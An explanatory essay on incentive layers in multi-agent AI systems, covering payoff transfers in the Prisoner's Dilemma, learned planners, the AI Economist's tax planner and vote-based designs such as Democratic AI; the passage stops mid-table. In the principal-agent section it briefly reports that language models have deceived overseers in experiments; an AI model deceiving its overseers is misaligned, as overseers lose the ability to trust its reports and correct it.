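# Who controls the incentive layer in multi-agent systems of AI agents

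## What an incentive layer is and which powers it contains

An incentive layer is a set of rules and mechanisms that add to or subtract from the rewards AI agents get from their environment. It applies when agents with different goals share an environment, such as delivery robots in a warehouse or software agents that buy and sell for different owners. The layer can include fees for actions that harm others, bonuses for helping, and payments that two agents arrange between themselves. Whoever controls these adjustments can change how the agents behave without rewriting the agents.

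The question of who controls the incentive layer has become more practical as software agents have begun to deal with one another directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economy in which agents transact and coordinate at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. If nobody can check each exchange as it happens, people have to rely more on standing rules about who earns what, and it matters more who sets those rules.

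### Agents, rewards and mixed motives

An agent here is a program that receives information about its environment and picks actions. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, the agent starts by acting mostly at random, and a training algorithm then shifts it towards the actions that brought more reward, often over thousands of attempts. Designers use the reward to express a goal. For example, a warehouse robot might earn one point for each order it delivers. A system's objective is the quantity its designers build it to maximize. A language model can take part without this training, because a user can instruct it to collect as many points as possible.

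When several agents share an environment, each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. Game theory calls any such situation a game, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts games by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed. If a warehouse gives every robot a point whenever any robot makes a delivery, the robots have the same objective and only need to coordinate. Two chess programs have opposed objectives, because a win for one is a loss for the other. But if the warehouse rewards each robot only for its own deliveries, the result is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. A jammed aisle delays both robots, but each still earns more points by going through first. Most realistic multi-agent environments mix cooperation and competition, according to the survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent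 Systems* (2026).

In that example, the robots and the building stayed the same, but changing the rule about who gets the point was enough to make teammates compete with each other some of the time.

### Why both agents defect

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small model of a mixed-motive game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested a version of it with two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. Two agents, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses the payoffs below, with A's reward first in each cell.

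| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, which means that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player has to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about how the other player reasons.

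Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Total welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when only one defects and 2 when both defect, so the only stable outcome also has the lowest total welfare.

Baumann and colleagues split the reason for defecting into two parts, which they call greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, here 4 − 3 = 1. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting, here 1 − 0 = 1. Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs, so a program with no feelings can face both. They are useful because they show how large a correction has to be.

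Most of the language models tested in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) behaved as the table predicts. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played four one-shot dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different numbers, under instructions to maximize their own points. Five of them almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The average payoff was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. The instructions surely explain much of this result, so it is weak evidence about models with other instructions. But it suggests that a capable agent with a selfish goal will find the dominant move, with or without explicit reasoning.

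If A and B expected to keep meeting, each could punish the other's defection later, and cooperation could hold without any change to the payoffs. An incentive layer changes the payoffs, so it can help even when the two agents will never meet again.

### A transfer of 1.5

An added rule moves 1.5 of the defector's reward to the cooperator whenever only one agent defects. This is a transfer, which moves reward from one agent to another without changing the total.

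| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The same is true for B, so each agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

The transfer leaves the total reward in each cell unchanged at 6, 4 or 2, but it changes which cell the agents end up in, raising total welfare from 2 to 6. The prospect of a transfer is enough to change their choices, so no reward changes hands once both cooperate.

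The figure of 1.5 comes from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which applies it to a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator. Greed and fear both equal 1 in that game too, so the same transfer works in both games, as would any transfer above 1. A transfer of 0.8 would leave defection dominant, because a lone defector in the earlier game would still keep 3.2.

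In Christoffersen and colleagues' version, the transfer is part of a contract that both agents have accepted. A planner, a central party that adds rewards and penalties to other agents' payoffs, could impose the same transfer. Baumann and colleagues include a "revenue-neutral" variant in which the planner may only redistribute reward among the players, and this planner could transfer 1.5 from a lone defector to a cooperator. The payoff table would be identical under either arrangement, so an agent that responds only to payoffs would act the same way.

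The table doesn't show who is in control, because it omits who chose 1.5, who could raise it to 3, and whether B could have declined.

### Six powers inside the word "control"

Control of an incentive layer includes at least six powers, and different parties can hold them.

1. Choosing the objective. Total welfare ranks mutual cooperation first, at 6, while an objective that counts only A's reward ranks A's lone defection first, at 4.
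2. Writing the rule. In the contract experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, every language model drafts a contract and the models then choose one draft by approval voting.
3. Observing conduct. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for safer markets of AI agents, includes a tamper-resistant ledger of the agents' transactions and decisions.
4. Moving the rewards. The same proposal describes a shared database that automatically charges an agent a high fee for submitting material that largely duplicates existing entries.
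5. Paying for the rewards. A bonus for cooperating can come out of an outside budget or out of the defector's earnings.
6. Changing or leaving the arrangement. An operator might halt a market during a cascade of failures, or an agent might refuse a contract and play the original game, which is a form of exit.

Whoever holds the power to observe can change what each agent receives without altering the rule or the objective. If both agents cooperate but the observer records A as a lone defector, the rule takes 1.5 from A and gives it to B, leaving A with 1.5 and B with 4.5. Total welfare is still 6, so checking the total would not reveal the false record.

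Incentives that produce the same behaviour can differ in who pays for them. If a bonus of 1.5 for every agent that cooperates replaces the transfer, cooperation is again dominant (4.5 against 4 if the other cooperates, 1.5 against 1 if it defects), but somebody has to supply 3 units every round for as long as both agents cooperate. A fine of 1.5 on every defector also works, and it costs nothing once everyone has stopped defecting. Designers often require what economists call budget balance, which roughly means that the payments fund themselves. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists it among the common conditions on transfers. The 1.5 transfer meets this condition, but the bonus does not.

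Whoever sets total welfare as the goal must still decide which rewards to count. The planner in Baumann and colleagues' paper maximizes the sum of the rewards from the original game, excluding its own additions. Otherwise, it could raise the total by handing out more bonuses while the agents kept defecting.

Whoever sets a rule also decides how much an agent loses by making a mistake. A transfer of either 1.5 or 4 would secure cooperation, and the choice would make no difference to two agents that never make mistakes. But an agent that accidentally defected against a cooperator would keep 2.5 under the smaller transfer and nothing under the larger one.

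### Planner, gifts and contracts

Research on incentives between AI agents has produced several ways to distribute these powers, three of which recur in arguments about control. One gives most of them to a planner. In Baumann and colleagues' design, the planner is itself a learning program that observes the players' actions and adjusts their rewards. The players can cooperate or defect, but they cannot decline the adjustments.

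Gifting needs no central party. One agent unilaterally gives reward to another, and neither makes a binding promise. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), each agent chooses, along with its ordinary move, whether to give away some of its own reward. The other agents gain what the giver loses, so the gift itself does not change the total reward.

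A contract makes future transfers depend on the agents' conduct, and it binds once all parties accept it. The proposer is the agent that chooses which contract to offer, and the enforcer is whoever observes conduct and carries out the agreed transfers. Christoffersen and colleagues let any single agent veto a proposal. After acceptance, the agents can still choose any action, but the environment's software applies the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

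The following table shows who holds which power in these particular designs. Other planners, gifts and contracts could divide the powers differently.

| Power | Planner | Gifts | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The researchers, who give the planner total welfare as its goal | The researchers, who give each agent its own reward as its goal | The researchers, who give each agent its own reward as its goal |
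| Writing the rule | The planner | Each giver, for its own gift | The proposer |
| Observing conduct | The planner | Nobody needs to | The environment's software |
| Moving the rewards | The planner | The environment's software | The environment's software |
| Paying | An outside budget, or the players if the planner may only redistribute | The giver | The parties, on the agreed terms |
| Changing or leaving | The researchers, who can switch the planner off | Each giver, by giving nothing | Any party, before acceptance |

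The researchers also hold some rule-writing power that the table leaves out. Baumann and colleagues cap how much the planner can add or subtract. Wang and colleagues fix the size of a gift in their experiments, so an agent decides only whether to give it. Christoffersen and colleagues designed the form of the contract by hand for their Prisoner's Dilemma, so the proposer chooses only the size of the payment for defecting. These are ordinary experimental choices, but somebody would still have to make them on a working platform, presumably whoever runs it, whether it used a planner, gifts or contracts.

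## The case for a single planner that maximizes total welfare

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A loses 1 by cooperating, whatever B does, and B gains 3. An agent that maximizes its own reward counts its loss and ignores B's gain. A planner that maximizes total welfare counts both, so it treats A's cooperation as an improvement of 2. The main argument for putting one party in charge of the incentive layer is that it can account for externalities, which are the harms and benefits an agent's actions have for others.

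Some externalities are hard for the agents in a system to see. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. The tax fell on the best builder, who then bought less wood and stone, and their prices dropped. A planner whose objective includes every agent's outcome can learn to account for such indirect effects, even if nobody has identified them beforehand.

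A planner also spares the agents from bargaining. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis that extends the 2018 planner work, describes how cooperation can fail even when everyone's payoffs are transparent, because the parties disagree about what is fair. One side might want to maximize the product of the two parties' gains (the Nash bargaining solution), while the other wants each party to get the same fraction of the most it could hope for (the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution). The number of possible pairwise negotiations also grows quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with a hundred. A planner can impose one outcome without waiting for agreement, but that outcome depends on a formula somebody chose in advance and isn't necessarily fair.

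Finally, a single planner has one objective, one set of rules and one operator, so it is clear what to audit and who is responsible. Zheng and colleagues call for inspectable code and full transparency in any policy that relies on economic simulations, but they concede that they cannot intuitively explain the tax rates their planner learned. An inspector could read the objective and the rates, and test the rates' effects, without finding out why the planner learned those rates.

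### How the planner learns which rewards to add

In the two-player games of Baumann and colleagues, each player has one parameter, a number that determines how often it cooperates. After each play of the game, a training algorithm adjusts this parameter slightly in the direction that raises the player's expected reward. This method is called gradient ascent because the gradient gives the direction and steepness of the increase in expected reward.

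The planner can add a different positive or negative amount for each player and each outcome of the game:

player's reward = original reward + added reward

The players learn from this sum, while the planner's objective counts only the original rewards. If the planner tried out a new bonus and immediately checked its own score, it would see no change, because the bonus affects the score only after it has changed what the players learn.

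Baumann and colleagues therefore make the planner look one learning step ahead. Suppose A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. From the payoff table, A's expected original reward is 1 − x + 3y, and total welfare is 2 + 2x + 2y. A's own reward falls by 1 for each unit of x, so A's training pushes x down, although total welfare rises by 2 for each unit of x. If the planner pays A 1.5 for cooperating, A's reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of x, and the same training algorithm pushes x up.

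The planner's learning rule automates this reasoning. For each player, it multiplies two quantities: how much a small change in the planner's settings would alter the player's next learning step, and how much that step would alter total welfare. It then adds up the products. In symbols, the planner's gradient is approximately

Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

where V is total welfare, Vᵢᵖ is the added reward that player i can expect, and ηᵢ sets the size of player i's learning steps. The symbols ∇ᵢ and ∇ₚ stand for slopes with respect to the player's and the planner's parameters. The formula treats welfare as a straight line over one step, which works only if the steps are small. Here they are, since with the paper's step size of 0.01 and x at 0.25, a bonus of 1.5 moves A's parameter by about 0.001.

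Baumann and colleagues took the idea for the look-ahead from LOLA, an algorithm in which an agent steers its opponent's learning to its own advantage. Their planner also steers the agents' learning, but does so to maximize total welfare.

Two rules limit how much the planner adds to players' rewards. A penalty with a weight of 0.0002 lowers the planner's score in proportion to the total size of the additions, and a cap keeps each addition between −3 and 3. Without a cap, the planner could give each player a bonus equal to everyone else's original rewards combined, so that every player would receive the total and have the same goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that scheme needs a bonus of 4 for a lone cooperator, which exceeds the cap, but a much smaller bonus also works.

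The main experiments also give the planner direct access to the players' parameters and exact gradients. The planner can use estimates instead, but it performs worse.

### Results with the planner switched on

Baumann and colleagues trained players in three games for 4,000 plays each, with ten training runs per game. Every player started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the payoffs given earlier, and all three games gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In their version of Chicken, a lone defector got 3.5 and a lone cooperator 2, so a player did better by defecting against a cooperator but not against another defector. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator 0, so the only reason to defect was fear that the other player would.

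| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation, with planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, planner may only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Total welfare, no planner | 2.024 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Total welfare, with planner | 5.975 | 5.995 | 5.964 |

The cooperation figures overstate how much the planner helped in Chicken. Without it, the players mostly ended up with one cooperating and one defecting, which already yields a total welfare of 5.5 out of a possible 6. The planner raised total welfare by about a tenth in Chicken and nearly tripled it in the other two games.

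In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by giving bonuses for cooperation. Once defection had become rare, fines cost less than bonuses, and the planner switched to fines. The amount it handed out per round then fell towards zero. The cost term led the planner to make this switch without anyone programming it to.

The redistribution runs matter because a planner may not always have an outside budget. Redistribution worked almost as well as free spending in Chicken and somewhat less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, the average was 69.2% with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points, which would be consistent with seven runs near 99% and three near zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best remedy in Stag Hunt is to make mutual defection less attractive and mutual cooperation more attractive, which a planner can't do by redistributing reward. But the transfer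 of 1.5 from a lone defector to a cooperator would make cooperation dominant in Stag Hunt too (3 against 0.5 if the other agent cooperates, 1.5 against 1 if it defects). So the failed runs seem to have failed because the planner didn't find a good rule, rather than because none exists.

The same method brought ten players to cooperate in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma. It did less well in the Coin Game, which Baumann tested in the thesis. Two agents, red and blue, move around a grid of nine squares and collect coins. Taking any coin earns an agent 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces the other agent's reward by 2. If both take every coin they can, each has an expected reward of 0. With the planner, total welfare ended up at least somewhat above this baseline, but learning took more than 100,000 episodes. Results varied widely across the five runs, and none reached full cooperation.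 In one run, one agent gained while the other did much worse than 0, which an objective that only adds up rewards does not prevent.

### A planner that sets taxes

In the economy that Zheng and colleagues simulated, agents earn between 10 and 30 coins for each house they build, depending on their skill, and every action takes effort. Each agent maximizes a utility that rises with its coins, though by less for each extra coin, and falls with its effort. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The same rates apply to everyone, and the system shares the revenue equally among the agents, so the taxes only redistribute coins. The planner can observe trades and what each agent owns, but not how skilled an agent is.

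Zheng and colleagues call the method two-level learning because both the agents and the planner learn by trial and error. At the inner level, agents look for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current taxes. At the outer level, the planner looks for taxes that lead to a good result once the agents have adapted. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. For example, an agent that faces high taxes before it has learned to earn anything may stop working.

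Zheng and colleagues deal with this by training in stages. The agents first learn in an economy without taxes, where the penalty for effort rises gradually. The researchers then add taxes, with rates capped at a low level at first. Early on, the planner sets its rates largely at random, so the agents learn under many different tax systems before the planner starts to optimize.

For comparison, the researchers ran the economy with no taxes, with rates adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, and with rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates optimal rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to taxation. The learned taxes closely matched the Saez rates in a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision, which is a useful check because the optimal rates there are known from theory.

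In the richer economy, the learned taxes did better than the Saez formula on both objectives that Zheng and colleagues tried. With four agents, the gain was over 8% on what they call the utilitarian objective and over 12% on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The untaxed economy was the most productive and the least equal. The learned taxes still did better than the formula even though the agents learned to avoid taxes by shifting income between years.

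An earlier paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), also tested a learned tax schedule on human participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The schedule balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula did, compared with a 16% advantage in simulation. This is some evidence that such a planner can work with people it never trained on, but it also suggests that the size of the gain depends on the simulated agents. The 2021 paper warns against applying its results to any real economy.

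### The same planner under two objectives

Neither objective is a simple sum of the agents' welfare. The utilitarian one averages the agents' utilities with more weight on those with low incomes, so an agent with a third of another's income counts three times as much. The other multiplies total income by an equality score, which is 1 if all agents have the same income and 0 if one agent has all of it.

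A made-up case with two agents shows how far the measures can diverge. For simplicity, it leaves out effort and treats every coin as equally valuable.

| Incomes | Sum | Average weighted towards the poor | Equality × sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 and 18 | 30 | 14.4 | 24 |

The outcome of 10 and 30 scores higher under both the plain sum and the weighted average, while 12 and 18 scores higher under the product. All three objectives sound reasonable, and whoever chooses among them decides which outcome counts as better.

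In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the choice of objective made little difference to the taxes the planner learned with four agents. With ten agents, the two objectives led to different patterns of rates on incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and taxes were lower overall when the planner maximized equality times productivity. Among existing tax systems, the Saez formula always scored higher than the US federal rates on the utilitarian objective, but the US rates often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

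The training procedure works with any computable objective, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage because the designer is free to choose. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future large-scale version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. Showing that the planner is efficient therefore doesn't settle whether its objective should come from an owner, an official or a vote.

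### Prices instead of trial and error

More recent work keeps the central planner but gives it less to do. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026), the planner writes down a formula for the system's loss, which measures how far the system is from its goal. It charges or pays each agent according to how much a small change in that agent's action would raise or lower the loss. Each agent subtracts its private cost and adjusts its action.

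Grassi's example is an assembly line with two agents. They choose amounts x₁ and x₂, which should add up to a target, and the loss is the square of the gap. Suppose the target is 10 and both agents start at 4. The planner's price is then +4 for each of them, so a little more output is worth 4 per unit. The second agent has no costs, so it raises its output. The first has a private cost of x₁², which rises by 8 per unit at this point, so it cuts back. The first agent ends up at 0 and the second at 10, and the planner never had to know either agent's costs.

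This answers an old objection to central planning, that the planner can't know what everyone else knows. Grassi proves that the only equilibrium is the outcome with the lowest overall loss, including the agents' costs. But the proof needs strong conditions:

- The planner has to know the system's loss as a smooth formula.
- The overall loss must be strictly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
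- Actions must be adjustable by degrees, which excludes a plain choice between cooperating and defecting.
- If all agents adjust at once, they must take small enough steps, and the planner needs an upper limit on how sharply their costs can curve.

Even then, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, so the guarantee is weaker than the dominance that the 1.5 transfer achieves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Grassi doesn't analyse agents that manipulate the adjustment process, for example by stopping early so that others adjust around them. The payments don't balance, so the planner has to cover any shortfall. Grassi leaves open for later work whether agents would join voluntarily.

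Grassi describes the approach as auditable because every agent follows an explicit price. An auditor could check each price against the formula, but Grassi says that whether the formula reflects human values is outside the paper's scope.

### When one party owns all the agents

A company that builds a system of agents for its own use has an obvious claim to choose the objective. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) starts from this kind of system, in which a principal, such as a supervising language model, splits a task among other agents and combines their answers. Economists call this a principal-agent problem when the agents know things the principal doesn't and may have different goals. The agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what it gets.

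Rauba and colleagues argue that language-model agents meet both conditions. Each agent sees material that the supervisor hasn't read, and its internal computations are hard to interpret. In experiments, models have also deceived overseers whose goals conflicted with their own. As a remedy, the paper proposes mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules lead self-interested parties to a chosen outcome. The designer can restrict what the agents may do or change their rewards. In the paper's example, the owner of a gold mine can't see whether a worker makes an effort. Paying the worker $100 only for finding gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

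Rauba and colleagues doubt that better technology will let the supervisor see everything. They argue that monitoring will probably stay costly, and that there would be little reason to delegate if it didn't. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for a planner like that of Baumann and colleagues, which observes every move, because a principal that can't see what its agents do can only reward results. Rauba and colleagues wrote a position paper and tested no mechanism on actual models.

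It also assumes that the principal's goal is the one that counts. Agency loss is by definition a loss to the principal, and the designer is either the human who builds the system or a higher-level agent. If one firm owns every robot in a warehouse, this seems harmless. A transfer of 1.5 from robot A to robot B changes a number in two of the firm's own programs and makes nobody poorer. Disputes about fairness between the robots don't arise, because the robots don't represent parties with competing claims. If the planner performs badly, the firm bears most of the loss, so it has good reason to fix the planner.

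The same firm might also run ten agents that sell its goods online. A planner that maximized the sum of their profits would reward them for not undercutting each other. Total welfare as the planner counts it would rise while customers paid more, because its total leaves customers out. So a single owner is not enough if the agents' actions heavily affect outsiders. The gold mine example has a similar gap. The owner has a right to the gold but doesn't own the worker, and the example works so neatly partly because the worker has no other job to go to.

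When the agents belong to different people, a transfer of 1.5 moves money from one person to another. Baumann compares the planner to a government or other authority charged with ensuring cooperation. A company that runs a marketplace may own the software that moves the payments, but owning it does not obviously give the company the right to decide how much one trader's loss counts against another's gain.

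## The case for letting those affected choose the planner's objective

A single planner can account for harms and benefits that individual agents ignore, but somebody has to choose the formula that combines them. One proposal would let the people or agents the planner governs choose what it maximizes, while the planner would still write the rules and reallocate rewards.

Calling the planner's objective "total welfare" leaves open how to combine individual returns. *Comparative Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Crop Planning Decision Support* (2024) defines total welfare for a group of greenhouses as a product. It adds 1 to each agent's return and multiplies the results, so returns of 3 and 3 score 16, while returns of 1 and 5 score 12, although both pairs add up to 6. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes in its summary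 of welfare economics that any specific formula for combining people's utilities requires value judgments.

A simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a gain in one measure of welfare can leave some of those affected behind. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the AI Economist's two-level learning to the United States. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strict to make their restrictions, and a federal planner chooses how much to pay citizens in subsidies. Every government maximizes its own weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. The federal economic index also subtracts the cost of borrowing to fund the subsidies.

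Federal-level welfare was 4.7% higher under the learned policies than under the policies governments had followed, but only 33 of the 51 state-level actors gained. Subsidies raise a state's welfare, and the learned policies paid out an average of just $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under the real policies. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the federal planner's weight on health relative to the economy, average recommended subsidies rose more than a hundredfold, to $4.4 trillion, and the states did considerably better. Trott and colleagues call their work descriptive rather than normative, and the simulation could not show which weight is right. If the designer has no special knowledge of the right weight, the people governed have at least as good a claim to choose it as the designer does.

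### Democratic AI: training a planner to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, replaced the welfare formula with votes. The team, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, tested the idea on people playing an investment game for real money.

Four players receive coins at the start of each round. The "head" player always gets 10, and the three "tail" players get the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Each player pays some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

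If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back 0.4, while the group gets 1.6 in total. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, although four players who start with the same amount would all gain if everyone contributed everything. This is a four-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules. If the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 to 17.6.

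| Rule | Basis for payment | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule had a weakness in an experiment with 756 players. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but led to unequal payouts. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but head players didn't increase their contributions because contributing could leave them worse off. In the example, the head player ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing.

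Koster and colleagues then trained a planner to find a more popular rule:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate people. Each network learned from earlier games to predict a player's next contribution, given what all four players had contributed and received. Training the planner directly on people would have cost too much and taken too long.
2. They gave these virtual players a voting formula. In pilot games, people's votes depended most on how much they received relative to their starting coins, so a virtual player usually voted for the rule that paid it more on this measure.
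3. They used reinforcement learning to train another network, the planner, to divide the fund in whatever way won the most virtual votes. Its opponent was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among many rules.
4. They held elections with new people. Each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. They could use data from these games to improve the virtual players and repeat the process.

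Each group's votes set the odds of a lottery, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of returning. This design gave nobody a reason to vote strategically. The majority that Koster and colleagues report for their rule is its share of votes across all groups.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
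| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. So people voted for a rule that compensated those who started with less and penalized free riders.

The learned rule's advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when inequality was greatest. It won 64.5% of votes when everyone started with 10 coins, but only 47.4% across the two most unequal settings, which was not reliably different from an even split. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also reports that the rule won 43.5% in the most unequal setting alone, where the head player started with 10 coins and each tail player with 2.

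The human referees were 61 former players, who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The preprint reports that the planner won 63.3% of the votes against them. The referees tended to give tail players too little credit for contributing generously from a small endowment. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But the referees practised on only a few games, while the planner had trained on about five million simulated ones.

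### What a planner trained on selfish players got wrong

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner with simulated players that, instead of imitating people, adjusted their contributions each round to raise their own return. These players voted by the same formula as before. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner learned to pay mainly the tail players, who cast three of the four votes, and to neglect the head player.

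With real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, which hurt the tail players too. If the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the fund can reach 25.6 coins when everyone contributes everything, but only 9.6 without the head player. Groups earned less overall under this rule, and 57.2% of participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. The two rules did about equally well when everyone started with the same amount.

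The planner in this experiment had the same objective, winning votes, but a worse model of how people respond to incentives. Choosing the objective is therefore not enough for the people affected to get what they want, because they also depend on whoever models their behaviour.

### Social Environment Design: voting on the objective itself

Players in Democratic AI vote on finished rules after trying them. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework, Social Environment Design, in which participants vote on the objective before the planner designs any rules.

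In each round, voters, who can be people or AI agents, choose from a predefined list of welfare formulas, such as the sum of everyone's utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off participant. The planner, which the paper calls the principal, then chooses rules that maximize the winning formula. There can be a limit on how far the rules may move from a starting point. The voters live under the rules for a while and then vote again.

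Voters need to know less to choose the planner's objective than to choose between tax schedules. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) observe in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that few citizens understand the details of taxation, but everyone can discuss what taxes should achieve.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a game in which agents pick apples. If they strip an area bare, its apples never grow back. The principal taxes the harvest and shares the revenue equally, and its objective is

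η × total apples + (1 − η) × apples of the worst-off agent

An agent's selfishness sets how much of its reward comes from its own apples and how much from its neighbours', and η is the average selfishness of the agents. The planner's objective in this example follows directly from these settings, so the agents don't vote. A more selfish population gets a planner that puts more weight on the total. Zhang and colleagues published the code but no experimental results.

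The framework also counts the principal's own preferences in the vote. An operator can use this to build in a moral constraint, but Zhang and colleagues note that it also covers an auctioneer who cares only about revenue. A platform could therefore adopt the framework and still give its participants no influence over the objective.

Later work has made such planners more practical. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original proposal, uses a language model as the principal. The model reads a description of the problem and the results of its earlier attempts, then proposes new rules. In three simulated dilemmas, it needed far fewer trials than earlier methods. The principal's payoff in this line of work is usually the sum of the players' rewards, and none of the paper's three listed contributions concerns voting.

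Gasztowtt and colleagues removed all information about the economy from the AI Economist's tax-setting network, and its performance didn't change. If fixed tax rates work as well as rates that respond to events, at least in that simulation, voters could compare a few fixed schedules and vote on them directly.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice of formula with a family of averages that has one adjustable number, p. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, at p = 0 it ranks outcomes by the product of the individual values, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. In the earlier two-agent example, incomes of 10 and 30 beat incomes of 12 and 18 on the ordinary average but lose on the worst-off income, 10 against 12. The ranking switches somewhere between p = −1 and p = −2, and few voters could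 say whether their preferred p is above or below that point. Instead of requiring a choice of p, Kim and colleagues compute a set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. They designed the set for decision-makers, but voters could also choose from it.

### Who writes the ballot

Koster and colleagues argue that their method relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of the burden of choosing an objective. It does so only in part, because they still recruited the voters from online platforms in the UK and the US, chose the rival rules, and gave each player one vote regardless of how much the player stood to gain or lose.

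The preprint presents the choice of rivals as a safeguard, because people keep some control over the planner by deciding what it competes against. This seems reasonable as protection against a bad planner, but it also lets whoever writes the ballot exclude an option that most voters would have preferred.

The order of voting can matter as much as the options. Suppose three owners of trading agents rank three objectives as follows.

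| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
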